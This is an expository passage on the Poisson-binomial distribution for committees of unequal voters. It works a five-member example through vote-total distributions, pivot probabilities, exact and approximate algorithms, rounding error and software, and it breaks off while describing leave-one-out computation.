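# The Poisson-binomial distribution for committees of unequal voters, and how to calculate pivot probabilities with it

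## Vote totals when members have different probabilities

The Poisson-binomial distribution describes the number of successes in a set of independent yes/no trials whose probabilities of success may differ. In a committee vote, each member's vote is a trial. Member i votes yes with probability p_i and no with probability 1 − p_i, and the vote total S is the number of yes votes among the n members. The motion passes if S reaches the quota q, the number of yes votes that the committee's rules require. For a simple majority with n odd, q = (n + 1)/2. The same distribution appears in survey sampling, finance and reliability engineering. Tang and Tang (2023) point out in their survey, *The Poisson Binomial Distribution*, that researchers in different fields know it under different names and often overlook each other's results.

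Independence means that learning how some members voted does not change the probabilities for the rest. The probability of any pattern of votes is then the product of the members' separate probabilities. Independent members may still agree nearly all the time if each is very likely to vote yes. Independence fails when something influences several members at once and the p_i do not already account for it, such as a party whip, a persuasive speech or a misleading document that everyone read.

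The probability p_i can be the chance that member i votes yes or, in a jury, the chance that member i votes for the correct option, which writers on juries call the member's competence. In the second case S counts correct votes. The arithmetic is the same, but the two readings are not interchangeable, as a model by the French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson shows. In *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), Poisson gave each juror a chance u of not being mistaken and the defendant a prior probability k of guilt. A juror then votes to convict with probability ku + (1 − k)(1 − u), by being right about a guilty defendant or wrong about an innocent one.

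Suppose k = 1/2 and two jurors have u = 0.9 and u′ = 0.8. Each votes to convict with probability 0.5, so if their votes to convict were independent, both would convict with probability 0.25. Poisson's formula for a double conviction is kuu′ + (1 − k)(1 − u)(1 − u′), which comes to 0.37. The jurors make their mistakes independently, but they are judging the same defendant, and so their votes to convict go together. In a jury, then, it is the number of correct votes that follows the Poisson-binomial distribution. The number of votes to convict follows it only once the defendant's guilt or innocence is held fixed. (Whether jurors really err independently is another matter. Oscar Sheynin, who translated the book into English, remarks that Poisson never mentioned dependence between jurors' decisions.)

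### Three ways to write the distribution

The most direct definition adds up coalitions. A coalition C is a set of members who vote yes while everyone else votes no. Its probability is the product of p_i over the members inside it and 1 − p_j over the members outside it, and the probability of exactly k yes votes is the sum over all coalitions of size k:

P(S = k) = Σ over C with |C| = k of [ Π (i in C) p_i × Π (j not in C) (1 − p_j) ]

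The running example from here on is a committee of five members who vote yes with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Exactly four yes votes can happen in five ways, one for each member who could cast the only no vote. The probability that only the 0.5 member votes no is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1512. The corresponding probabilities for the 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 members are 0.1008, 0.0648, 0.0378 and 0.0168. The probability of exactly four yes votes is the sum, 0.3714.

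Summing over coalitions by hand is manageable for five members, who have 32 coalitions in total, but impractical for thirty, who have 155,117,520 coalitions of exactly fifteen people.

The second definition gets the same numbers from a product. Give each member the factor (1 − p_i + p_i z), where z is only a marker that counts yes votes, and multiply the factors together:

G(z) = (1 − p_1 + p_1 z)(1 − p_2 + p_2 z) … (1 − p_n + p_n z)

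Expanding the product means picking one term from every bracket, either p_i z (member i votes yes) or 1 − p_i (member i votes no). Each set of picks corresponds to one coalition, and the power of z in the resulting term is the coalition's size. So the coefficient of z^k is P(S = k). G is the probability generating function of S. Poisson gave both definitions in 1837. He described the sum of products, then restated the rule as a product with two markers, u and v, for the two outcomes, and multiplied it out for three trials.

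Third, if all the p_i equal a common value p, every coalition of size k has the same probability, and the sum collapses to the number of such coalitions times that probability:

P(S = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. This is the ordinary binomial distribution, the special case of equal members.

The Poisson-binomial distribution is sometimes confused with the Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, its mean, and puts some probability on every whole number from 0 upwards. Le Cam's *An Approximation Theorem for the Poisson Binomial Distribution* (1960), which already treated "Poisson binomial" as a common name, studies how closely a Poisson distribution with the same mean approximates the Poisson-binomial. The approximation is good when the sum of the p_i² is small compared with the sum of the p_i, which in practice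 means that every member is unlikely to vote yes. Most committees are far from meeting this condition. For the running committee, the two sums are 2.55 and 3.5, and a Poisson distribution with mean 3.5 would put a probability of about 0.14 on six or more yes votes from five people.

### Multiplying out the running committee

The product is easy to build up one member at a time. The first two factors give

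(0.1 + 0.9z)(0.2 + 0.8z) = 0.02 + 0.26z + 0.72z²

where the middle coefficient is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, the two ways of getting one yes vote from two people. Every later member works the same way. To find the new probability of k yes votes, multiply the old probability of k by the newcomer's chance of voting no, multiply the old probability of k − 1 by the newcomer's chance of voting yes, and add. When the third member (0.7) joins, for instance, the probability of two yes votes becomes 0.72 × 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.398.

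| Members included | 0 yes | 1 yes | 2 yes | 3 yes | 4 yes | 5 yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | | | | |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 | | | |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 | | |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.0404 | 0.2144 | 0.4404 | 0.3024 | |
| all five | 0.0012 | 0.0214 | 0.1274 | 0.3274 | 0.3714 | 0.1512 |

Each row adds up to 1, which provides a check on hand arithmetic. The order of the members does not affect the last row. With a quota of three, the motion passes with probability 0.3274 + 0.3714 + 0.1512 = 0.850. If the five probabilities are competences instead, 0.850 is the probability that the majority is right. Faster algorithms for large committees refine this procedure.

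### Mean, variance and peak

The mean of S is the sum of the p_i, or n·p̄, where p̄ is the average probability. For the example committee, p̄ = 0.7 and the mean is 3.5. A committee of unequal members has the same expected total as one of the same size whose members all have probability p̄.

The variance, the usual measure of how widely the total scatters around its mean, does depend on the differences. Each member contributes p_i(1 − p_i), and because the votes are independent the contributions add. Tang and Tang write the sum in a form that separates the average from the spread:

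Var(S) = n·p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)²

The first term is the variance of a binomial with the average probability. The second is subtracted and never negative, so for a given average probability, the variance is largest when all members have the same probability. Hoeffding described this as well known in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*. In the running committee, the binomial term is 5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.05, the squared deviations sum to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10, and the variance is 1.05 − 0.10 = 0.95.

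For a given committee size and mean vote total, the total varies less when members have different probabilities of voting yes than when they all have the same one. For example, ten members who each vote yes with probability 0.5 have a mean total of 5 and a variance of 2.5. If five members always vote yes and five always vote no, the mean is still 5, but the variance is 0. Different probabilities put some members closer to 0 or 1, where their votes are more predictable.

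The binomial's extra variance comes from randomness in who fills the seats. If each of five seats were filled by drawing one of the running committee's members at random, with replacement, each seat's vote would be yes with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The total would then be exactly binomial with variance 1.05, of which 0.95 comes from how the drawn members vote and 0.10 from which members are drawn. The real committee has a fixed membership, so its variance is only 0.95. Tang and Tang make the same comparison with survey sampling, where fixing the number of people taken from each community gives a better estimate of the overall proportion than sampling the whole population at random.

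The distribution rises to one peak and then falls, except that two neighbouring totals sometimes tie for the top. This follows from the product G(z). Factor i is zero at z = −(1 − p_i)/p_i, so all the roots of G are real (for the running committee they are −1/9, −1/4, −3/7, −2/3 and −1). Newton's inequality for polynomials with only real roots then implies that P(S = k)² is greater than P(S = k − 1) × P(S = k + 1) wherever those neighbours have positive probability. *Sum the Probabilities to m and Stop* (2024) uses this property, called log-concavity, to prove the single peak without a longer direct proof. Log-concavity means that the ratio of each probability to the one before it keeps shrinking. In the running committee the ratios are about 17.8, 5.95, 2.57, 1.13 and 0.41. The probabilities rise while the ratio is above 1 and fall once it drops below 1. The ratio can equal 1 at most once,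 so at most two totals can share the peak.

When members vote independently, G(z) has only real roots, so some distributions of vote totals cannot come from independent members. For example, three members who always vote together, and vote yes half the time, have G(z) = 1/2 + z³/2. Two of its roots are not real, so no choice of p_1, p_2 and p_3 reproduces their totals.

As for where the peak lies, Darroch (1964), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (the same title as Hoeffding's paper), proved that it is always within one vote of the mean. More exactly, if the mean lies between the whole numbers k and k + 1, then:

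- the peak is at k if the mean is below k + 1/(k + 2);
- the peak is at k + 1 if the mean is above k + 1 − 1/(n − k + 1);
- in between, either is possible, and so is a tie.

For five members and k = 3, the two boundaries are 3.2 and about 3.67. The example committee's mean of 3.5 is between them, so the mean alone does not determine whether the peak is at three or four. For this committee, it is at four. A committee with three certain yes votes and two members at 0.25 also has a mean of 3.5, but its peak is at three, with probability 0.5625 against 0.375 for four.

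*Why Distance Two Is Exceptional for Poisson–Binomial Point Probabilities* (Kleiner, 2026) extends this kind of rule to totals that are not neighbours. Any single total of k + 3 or more yes votes can be likelier than k only if the mean exceeds k + 1. In the running committee, five yes votes (0.1512) are likelier than two (0.1274), which would be impossible with a mean of 3 or less. The threshold is different when the totals differ by exactly two. For five yes votes to be likelier than three, the mean must exceed about 3.80, so this cannot happen in a committee with a mean of 3.5, however unequal its members' probabilities.

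### What makes a member pivotal

A member is pivotal when the motion passes if they vote yes and fails if they vote no, with everyone else's vote unchanged. The pivot probability is the chance that a member is pivotal.

Write S(−i) for the others' total, the number of yes votes among everyone except member i. If S(−i) is q or more, the motion passes whatever i does. If it is q − 2 or less, the motion fails whatever i does, because one more vote is not enough. Only when S(−i) is exactly q − 1 does i's vote matter. The pivot probability is therefore

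P(S(−i) = q − 1)

and it contains neither i's vote nor p_i. In the running committee the first member's 0.9 has no effect on that member's own pivot probability, though it affects the other four. The others' total is itself a Poisson-binomial variable, with n − 1 members instead of n, and Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, uses it in just this way to analyse how committee members respond to an agenda-setter's proposals.

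A member's pivot probability is not given directly by the distribution of S, because the total at which a member is pivotal depends on how that member voted. Suppose the example committee passes a motion by three votes to two. Each yes voter was pivotal, since the other four members cast two yes votes, but neither no voter was, since the other four cast three. If the motion fails with two yes votes, the three no voters were pivotal. So neither P(S = 3) nor P(S = 2) is any member's pivot probability.

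A member's influence can also be defined as the probability that the motion passes when i votes yes minus the probability that it passes when i votes no. The motion needs S(−i) to be at least q − 1 in the first case and at least q in the second. If the votes are independent, i's vote carries no information about S(−i), so the difference is exactly the pivot probability, P(S(−i) = q − 1). Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, calls the pivot probability absolute influence and the difference conditional influence, and notes that they generally differ when votes are dependent. The three-member bloc is an extreme case. Under majority rule, the other two members always cast zero or two yes votes, so no member is ever pivotal and the absolute influence is 0. Yet the motion passes whenever a given member votes yes and fails whenever that member votes no, so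 the conditional influence is 1.

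## Computing the distribution of the vote total

Every pivot probability is one value of a Poisson-binomial distribution, so a method that computes the whole distribution also gives pivot probabilities. One such method is to sum over all coalitions, but n members form 2^n of them. Thirty members form about 1.07 billion, and Hong (2011), in *On Computing the Distribution Function for the Sum of Independent and Non-identical…*, considers enumeration impractical from about thirty members. A modern computer might still be fast enough for thirty, but each further member doubles the work. At a billion coalitions per second, fifty members would take 13 days and sixty would take 36 years.

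Faster methods exist because a committee has only n + 1 possible vote totals, however many coalitions produce them.

### Adding one member at a time

Let R(k, m) be the probability that the first m members cast exactly k yes votes. Start from R(0, 0) = 1, treat R as zero when k is negative or larger than m, and bring in the members one by one:

R(k, m) = (1 − p_m) R(k, m − 1) + p_m R(k − 1, m − 1)

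This is the rule that built the running committee's table row by row, written as a formula. In Python it takes three lines:

```
dist = [1.0]
for p in [0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5]:
    dist = [(1 - p) * a + p * b for a, b in zip(dist + [0.0], [0.0] + dist)]
```

Each entry takes two multiplications and one addition. Tang and Tang count about 3n²/2 operations for the whole distribution, or 15,000 for a committee of 100 and 1.5 million for a committee of 1,000. A single value P(S = k) takes only about 3k(n − k) operations, because many entries of the table cannot lead to a total of k. Reversing the step removes a member from a finished distribution.

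A program can store n + 1 numbers instead of the whole table by overwriting one row in place, from the largest k down, so that the two old entries needed for each new one are still available. Hong's 2011 implementation needed about 4 GB of memory for 15,000 trials. According to Debian's copy of the introduction to PoissonBinomial, a later R package, Hong's program stores (n + 1)² numbers and PoissonBinomial stores 3(n + 1).

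If we only need the probability that the motion passes, the program can also merge all totals of q or more into one entry. A yes vote when the count is q − 1 moves probability into that entry, and no probability leaves it. For the example committee with a quota of three, the final value of this entry is 0.850.

### The recursion through the odds

Another exact method works with each member's odds of voting yes, o_j = p_j/(1 − p_j). Every factor of the generating function G(z) splits as (1 − p_j)(1 + o_j z). The probability of no yes votes is therefore the product of all the (1 − p_j), and P(S = k) is that number times the sum, over all coalitions of size k, of the product of their members' odds. Newton's identities, a classical result about polynomials, replace these coalition sums with sums of powers. Write t_l for the sum of the l-th powers of the odds, t_l = Σ o_j^l. Then

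P(S = k) = (1/k) × [t_1 P(S = k − 1) − t_2 P(S = k − 2) + t_3 P(S = k − 3) − …]

with the signs alternating until the last term, which contains P(S = 0).

In the running committee the odds are 9, 4, 2.333, 1.5 and 1, so t_1 = 17.83, t_2 = 105.69 and t_3 = 810.08. Starting from P(S = 0) = 0.0012, the recursion gives 0.0214 for one yes vote and 0.1274 for two. For three it gives the correct value, (2.2720 − 2.2619 + 0.9721)/3 = 0.3274.

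Tang and Tang count about k² + 2kn operations to compute one value P(S = k) with this recursion, so it takes fewer operations than adding members one at a time when k is below a quarter of n. Computing the whole distribution takes about 3n² operations, twice as many as adding members one at a time.

The recursion loses accuracy when large terms nearly cancel, as two terms near 2.27 do in the example. The terms grow at the next two steps. To find P(S = 5), the recursion adds and subtracts 6.62, 34.60, 103.20, 146.65 and 72.18, leaving 0.756, which it divides by five to get 0.1512. This loses two or three digits of accuracy, even though the committee has only five members and none has a probability of voting yes above 0.9. A member with probability 0.99 has odds of 99, and the tenth power of 99 is about 9 × 10^19. A computer normally keeps about 16 significant digits, so cancellation between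 terms of that size can leave no correct digits. The method also cannot handle a member who is certain to vote yes, because that member's odds are infinite.

Hong found that the method broke down on most test cases, including one with only thirty trials. It worked for 3,000 trials with probabilities between 0.001 and 0.02 but failed for 3,000 with probabilities between 0.98 and 0.999. Counting no votes instead of yes votes nearly turns the second case into the first, so the method can still work for a committee of near-certain supporters. This change doesn't help when a committee has both strong supporters and strong opponents.

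### The Fourier formula

G(z) is a polynomial of degree n, and any n + 1 of its values determine its coefficients, which are the probabilities of the vote totals. In 2010 Fernández and Williams published a formula that recovers the probabilities from the values of G at n + 1 evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. Hong reached the same formula by a simpler route. With ω = 2π/(n + 1), the points are z_l = exp(√−1 · ωl) for l = 0, 1, …, n. The calculation has two steps:

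1. At each point, multiply out x_l = Π_j (1 − p_j + p_j z_l).
2. For each total k, compute P(S = k) = (1/(n + 1)) Σ_l x_l z_l^(−k).

The second step works because x_l is the sum of P(S = m) z_l^m over all totals m. Multiplying by z_l^(−k) makes the m = k term equal to P(S = k) for every l. The values of each other term are evenly spaced around a circle as l runs from 0 to n, so they sum to zero. The sum over l is therefore (n + 1)P(S = k), and dividing by n + 1 gives P(S = k).

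The example committee needs six points, 60 degrees apart on the unit circle. For k = 3, the multiplier z_l^(−3) alternates between 1 and −1. The value x_0 is 1, and x_3 is 0 because the factor for the member who votes yes with probability 0.5 is zero at z = −1. The real parts of x_1 and x_5 are −0.4893, those of x_2 and x_4 are −0.0071, and the imaginary parts cancel in pairs. The probability of exactly three yes votes is (1 + 0.4893 − 0.0071 − 0 − 0.0071 + 0.4893)/6 = 0.3274, as before.

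The fast Fourier transform carries out the second step for all k at once, using a number of operations proportional to n log n. The first step takes more work because it multiplies n factors at each point. Tang and Tang estimate that it needs about 3n² operations even after using the symmetry between x_l and x_(n+1−l), so the total work still grows with the square of the committee's size. In Hong's timings on a 2011 workstation, both this method and the one-at-a-time recursion took less than ten milliseconds for up to 500 trials. At 15,000 trials, the Fourier method took between 4.6 and 6.0 seconds and the recursion took between 7.6 and 8.5 seconds.

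The computation is faster when members fall into a few types, with the same probabilities within each type, because each product then reduces to a few powers. *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (2026) applies Hong's approach to sums with only two kinds of random term, which takes time proportional to n log n.

### Splitting the committee

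The quickest general method divides the committee into groups, finds the distribution of each group's total, and merges the groups. If A and B are the totals of two groups, then

P(A + B = k) = Σ_a P(A = a) × P(B = k − a)

an operation known as convolution. Put the 0.9 and 0.8 members in one group, with probabilities 0.02, 0.26 and 0.72 for zero, one and two yes votes. The other three members have 0.06, 0.29, 0.44 and 0.21 for zero to three. Three yes votes can then arise as 0 + 3, 1 + 2 or 2 + 1, with probability 0.02 × 0.21 + 0.26 × 0.44 + 0.72 × 0.29 = 0.3274. Adding one member at a time is the special case in which the second group is a single person.

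Biscarri, Zhao and Brunner (2018), in *A simple and fast method for computing the Poisson binomial distribution function*, developed two convolution methods. They first showed that direct convolution is efficient. Their second method computes the distributions for small groups of voters directly, then merges them in pairs with the fast Fourier transform until one group remains. Each round of merging takes on the order of n log n operations for n voters, and the number of rounds grows like log n. For a million voters that makes hundreds of millions of operations, up to a constant factor, against 1.5 trillion for adding voters one at a time. Biscarri and colleagues report that both methods are faster and more accurate than the existing ones, which overturns Hong's general preference for the Fourier formula.

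Few committees need the tree. In the R implementation the two versions give identical results for up to 750 members.

### Rounding error

Hong checked the exact methods on cases with three groups of trials, where all trials in a group have the same probability of success. The correct distribution is then a convolution of three ordinary binomials, which existing software computes accurately. The error measure is the sum of the absolute errors in P(S ≤ k) over all k.

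| Trials | Probabilities | One at a time | Fourier formula | Odds recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 at 0.01, 5 at 0.5, 15 at 0.99 | 7.0 × 10^−16 | 1.4 × 10^−14 | failed |
| 300 | 100 at 0.01, 50 at 0.5, 150 at 0.99 | 4.7 × 10^−14 | 1.9 × 10^−12 | failed |
| 3,000 | 1,000 at 0.01, 500 at 0.5, 1,500 at 0.99 | 1.1 × 10^−11 | 3.6 × 10^−10 | failed |
| 3,000 | 1,000 at 0.001, 500 at 0.01, 1,500 at 0.02 | 9.4 × 10^−11 | 3.1 × 10^−11 | 1.6 × 10^−10 |
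| 3,000 | 1,000 at 0.999, 500 at 0.99, 1,500 at 0.98 | 1.1 × 10^−14 | 1.4 × 10^−9 | failed |

Adding one member at a time was more accurate in four of these five cases, and about 100,000 times more accurate in the last one, where nearly everybody votes yes. Still, an error of 10^−9 spread over 3,001 values is far too small to affect an estimate of whether a motion will pass.

This measure is absolute, though, so a method can do well on it and still get very small probabilities badly wrong. The Fourier formula adds up terms of size up to 1, and the computer stores each with an error of around 10^−16, so the answer has an error of roughly that size however small the true value is. Suppose thirty members each vote yes with probability 0.99. The probability of exactly fifteen yes votes is C(30, 15) × 0.99^15 × 0.01^15, or about 1.3 × 10^−22. The Fourier formula would return rounding error many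 thousands of times larger, and possibly negative. The PoissonBinomial introduction on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, reports that a rival package, poisbinom, which uses the Fourier formula, sometimes produces negative probabilities in the tails.

Adding members one at a time avoids cancellation because it only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers, so rounding errors stay small relative to the answer. Each member adds at most about three rounding errors, each about 10^−16 in relative size, which leaves roughly twelve correct digits for a committee of a thousand, even in the far tail. When p_j is extremely close to 1, though, it is better to enter 1 − p_j directly, since subtracting a rounded p_j from 1 loses digits. Numbers below about 10^−308 also lose accuracy in double precision, and slightly smaller ones become zero.

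An error of 10^−16 is negligible when calculating the probability that a motion passes. It can matter in arguments about strategic voting, which compare the chance of being pivotal in one state of the world with the chance in another. In a lopsided committee, both chances can be smaller than the error, and the ratio of their computed values is then meaningless.

For committees too large to add up one by one, *Exactly computing the tail of the Poisson-Binomial Distribution* (2020) combines fast computation with an exponential shift. The idea is to multiply every member's odds by the same factor s, so that the rare total becomes a common one, compute the distribution of this altered committee, and then convert back:

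P(S = k) = s^(−k) × G(s) × P_s(S = k)

where P_s refers to the altered committee. For the thirty members at 0.99, choosing s = 1/99 brings each of them to probability 0.5. Fifteen yes votes then have probability 0.1445, which any method computes accurately, and multiplying by 99^15 × 0.02^30 gives 1.3 × 10^−22 again. The paper's tests found the shifted method immune to the large relative errors that other methods, exact and approximate, can make in the tail. Its R package was also competitive with the fastest programs for the entire distribution.

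### Software

In Python, SciPy includes the distribution as `scipy.stats.poisson_binom`, with functions for single probabilities (`pmf`), cumulative probabilities (`cdf`) and upper tails (`sf`). The upper-tail function is sometimes more accurate than subtracting the cumulative probability from 1, because the subtraction can lose significant digits.

The R package PoissonBinomial, which reached version 1.2.8 in a July 2026 build, implements the algorithms above. Its "Convolve" method adds members one at a time, "DivideFFT" (the default) uses the tree, and "Characteristic" uses the Fourier formula. Junge documents the package in *Efficient Computation of Ordinary and Generalised Poisson Binomial Distributions*. Junge warns that rounding may make it return probabilities of exactly zero when there are many trials or many very small probabilities. Hong's package, poibin, is also available but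 is slower for large problems.

The R package also covers members whose votes carry different weights. The vote total then follows the generalized Poisson-binomial distribution, and *An Algorithm for Computing the Distribution Function of the Generalized Poisson-Binomial Distribution* (2017) gives a Fourier method for computing it.

### Approximations

Because the exact methods take so little computation, approximations are mainly useful for very large electorates, for algebra, and for programs that evaluate the distribution thousands of times. One of Hong's applications required 10,000 evaluations.

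The normal approximation replaces the vote total with a bell curve that has the same mean μ = Σp_i and standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Since the curve is continuous and vote totals are whole numbers, the usual version adds half a vote, the continuity correction:

P(S ≤ k) ≈ Φ((k + 0.5 − μ)/σ)

The committee in the running example has μ = 3.5 and σ = 0.975. For exactly three yes votes, the formula gives Φ(0) − Φ(−1.026) = 0.348, while the true probability is 0.3274. The half vote matters a lot in a committee this small, reducing the largest error in any cumulative probability from 0.173 to 0.023.

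The remaining error comes mostly from lopsidedness. A bell curve is symmetric, while the running committee's distribution leans towards high totals and trails off towards low ones. Hong recommends a refinement by Volkova (1996) that corrects for this, using the skewness γ = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(1 − 2p_i)/σ³:

P(S ≤ k) ≈ Φ(x) + γ(1 − x²)φ(x)/6, with x = (k + 0.5 − μ)/σ

where φ is the standard normal density. Values below 0 or above 1 can occur, and Hong resets them to 0 or 1. For the running committee γ = −0.324, and the probability of exactly three yes votes becomes 0.325.

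The Poisson approximation fits most committees badly because its variance, which equals its mean, is too large. Röllin's translated Poisson reduces the variance by adding a fixed whole number of votes to a Poisson variable with a smaller mean. Tang and Tang define this number as the whole part of μ − σ². Here μ − σ² = 2.55, so the approximation is 2 plus a Poisson variable with mean 1.5.

| | 0 yes | 1 yes | 2 yes | 3 yes | 4 yes | 5 yes | 6 or more | Distance from exact |
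|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0012 | 0.0214 | 0.1274 | 0.3274 | 0.3714 | 0.1512 | 0 | |
| Normal | 0.0010 | 0.0190 | 0.1324 | 0.3475 | 0.3475 | 0.1324 | 0.0201 | 0.045 |
| Refined normal | 0.0026 | 0.0259 | 0.1246 | 0.3253 | 0.3698 | 0.1401 | 0.0117 | 0.018 |
| Poisson | 0.0302 | 0.1057 | 0.1850 | 0.2158 | 0.1888 | 0.1322 | 0.1424 | 0.31 |
| Translated Poisson | 0 | 0 | 0.2231 | 0.3347 | 0.2510 | 0.1255 | 0.0656 | 0.17 |

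The last column gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The translated Poisson is close for three yes votes only by chance, since its values for two and four are less accurate. The refined normal is not always more accurate than the plain normal. The exact probability that at least three members vote yes is 0.850, while the plain normal gives 0.8475 and the refined normal gives 0.8469.

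Hong's tests on larger numbers of trials, with six patterns of probabilities, favour the refined normal approximation more clearly. In one skewed pattern with 200 trials, the summed absolute error in the cumulative probabilities was 0.014 for the refined normal, 0.080 for the plain normal and 0.39 for the Poisson. At 15,000 trials the figures were 0.0016, 0.093 and 2.5. The plain normal's total error does not shrink as the committee grows because each value becomes more accurate but there are more values to sum over.

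All of these approximations have proven error bounds, but for committees the bounds are mostly too loose to help. For the normal without the half-vote correction, Tang and Tang quote an upper bound of 0.7915/σ on the error in any cumulative probability. For the running committee this bound is 0.81, while the actual maximum error is 0.173. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require σ to exceed 79, which takes at least 25,000 voters. The distance between the Poisson and the exact distribution is at most (1 − e^(−μ))/μ × Σp_i², or 0.71 here. The translated Poisson's bound, (2 + √(Σ p_i³(1 − p_i)))/σ², is 2.8, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

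The Poisson bound becomes useful for nearly unanimous committees if one counts the rare votes. In a committee of twenty who each vote yes with probability 0.95, the number of votes against has mean 1, and the bound is 0.032. The Poisson approximation gives a probability of 0.368 that nobody votes against, and the exact probability is 0.358.

A pivot probability requires the probability of a single total, for which the corresponding result is a local limit theorem. Equation (10) in Tang and Tang's survey is wrong, because it bounds the difference between P(S = k) and φ((k − μ)/σ) by a constant divided by σ, which cannot hold for large committees. As σ grows, P(S = k) and the bound both shrink towards zero, while φ(0) stays at 0.3989. The quantity that approaches the normal density is σ·P(S = k). With 100 members at probability 0.5, for example, σ is 5 and P(S = 50) is 0.0796, so σ·P(S = 50)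 is 0.398.

Two independent statements of the theorem include the missing factor. Fountoulakis, Kang and Makai (2019), in *Resolution of a conjecture on majority dynamics*, a paper about networks whose nodes repeatedly adopt the majority view of their neighbours, prove that

|σ·P(S = k) − φ((k − μ)/σ)| ≤ 50/σ

for independent trials with any probabilities, as long as σ is above zero. *Potential Hessian Ascent III* (2026) has the same left-hand side with a slightly weaker bound, a constant times log²(σ)/σ. So the approximation to use is P(S = k) ≈ φ((k − μ)/σ)/σ. The constant 50 is a by-product of the proof and no guide to the real error: the bound drops below the peak of the density itself only when σ exceeds 125. For exactly three yes votes in the running committee, the formula gives 0.359, a little worse than the 0.348 from differencing the continuity-corrected curve.

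### Which method to use

For a committee of up to about a thousand members, adding members one at a time is a good way to compute the distribution of the vote total. The code is three lines, runs instantly, and is accurate even for tiny probabilities. With 10,000 or 20,000 members it takes seconds, and it is still the safe choice if very small probabilities matter.

For larger electorates, or for repeated calculations with thousands of voters, the tree method is faster, and its error is negligible for pass probabilities and for vote totals near the mean. If the quantity of interest is below about 10^−12, the tree method should be combined with the exponential shift. Hong recommends the refined normal approximation when there are more than 2,000 trials and a program has to evaluate the distribution many times. In that setting, it is reasonable for cumulative probabilities in the middle of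 the distribution but poor far out in the tails, where a small absolute error can exceed the probability itself. A binomial with the average probability is another shortcut, and its errors follow a different pattern.

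## Computing each member's pivot probability

Each member's pivot probability, P(S(−i) = q − 1), comes from the distribution of the other members' votes, so a committee of n requires n slightly different distributions. The challenge is to remove each member in turn without recomputing the whole distribution.

### The pivot probability as a slope

Because the votes are independent, the chance of passing is a weighted average over member i's two possible votes:

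P(S ≥ q) = p_i P(S(−i) ≥ q − 1) + (1 − p_i) P(S(−i) ≥ q)

The two probabilities on the right differ by the pivot probability, so

P(S ≥ q) = P(S(−i) ≥ q) + p_i P(S(−i) = q − 1)

Neither probability in the last line depends on p_i, so the chance of passing is linear in p_i, with slope equal to the pivot probability. In the running committee under simple majority, the four colleagues of the 0.9 member cast three or more yes votes with probability 0.562 and exactly two with probability 0.320. The chance of passing is 0.562 + 0.320 × 0.9 = 0.850, as before. If this member were certain to vote yes, the chance of passing would rise by 0.1 × 0.320, to 0.882.

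The line is exact when one member's probability changes, but not when two change. Changing both p_i and p_j adds a term equal to the product of the two changes times [P(T = q − 2) − P(T = q − 1)], where T is the number of yes votes among everyone except i and j. Raising the 0.9 member to 1 adds 0.032 on its own, and raising the 0.8 member to 0.9 adds 0.0305 on its own. Doing both also adds the extra term, 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.29 − 0.44) = −0.0015, so the motion passes with probability 0.911.

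The same slope appears in game theory through Owen's multilinear extension, a polynomial that Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. For a voting body, Kaniovski (2007), in *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power*, writes it as a sum over winning coalitions, where each term is the product of x_j for the members inside the coalition and 1 − x_j for the members outside it. Setting x_j = p_j for every member gives the coalition formula for P(S ≥ q). The polynomial's partial derivative with respect to x_i at (p_1, …, p_n) is member i's pivot probability. Domènech, Giménez and Puente (2015), in *Some properties for probabilistic and multinomial (probabilistic) values on cooperative games*, treat this derivative as a general measure of a player's worth in a game and interpret p_j as player j's tendency to join coalitions.

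Kaniovski warns that the derivative is the probability of being decisive only if the votes are independent. Otherwise, the actual joint probabilities of the coalitions must replace the products. For dependent votes, Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, still define influence as the difference between two chances of winning, but they hold the distribution of the other votes fixed, so the difference excludes anything a member's vote might reveal about the others.

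Reliability engineers call this slope the Birnbaum importance of a component, meaning the rate at which a system's chance of working rises with the reliability of that component. A committee with quota q corresponds to a machine that works when at least q of its n parts work. For a committee within a committee, the slopes multiply by the chain rule. Suppose the majority decision of the committee in the running example counts as one vote on a board of three, whose other two members vote yes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The committee's vote decides the board's outcome when those two disagree, which happens with probability 0.5. If the board members vote independently of the committee, the 0.9 member therefore decides the board's outcome with probability 0.320 × 0.5 = 0.16.

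### Three ways to leave each member out

The simplest procedure is to drop member i from the list, build the distribution of the remaining n − 1 votes one member at a time, and read off the entry for q − 1. Repeating this for every member takes about 3n³/2 operations. For a committee of 100 that is 1.5 million, which is negligible, but for 1,000 members it is 1.5 billion, which takes a few minutes in plain Python. Members with the same probability have the same pivot probability, so one run per distinct value is enough.

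Most of that work is repetition. The committee without its third member and the committee without its fourth have nearly everyone in common. Building distributions from both ends avoids the waste. Let L_i be the distribution of yes votes among the members listed before i, and R_i the distribution among the members listed after i. The others' total is the sum of the two groups' totals, so

P(S(−i) = q − 1) = Σ_a L_i(a) × R_i(q − 1 − a)

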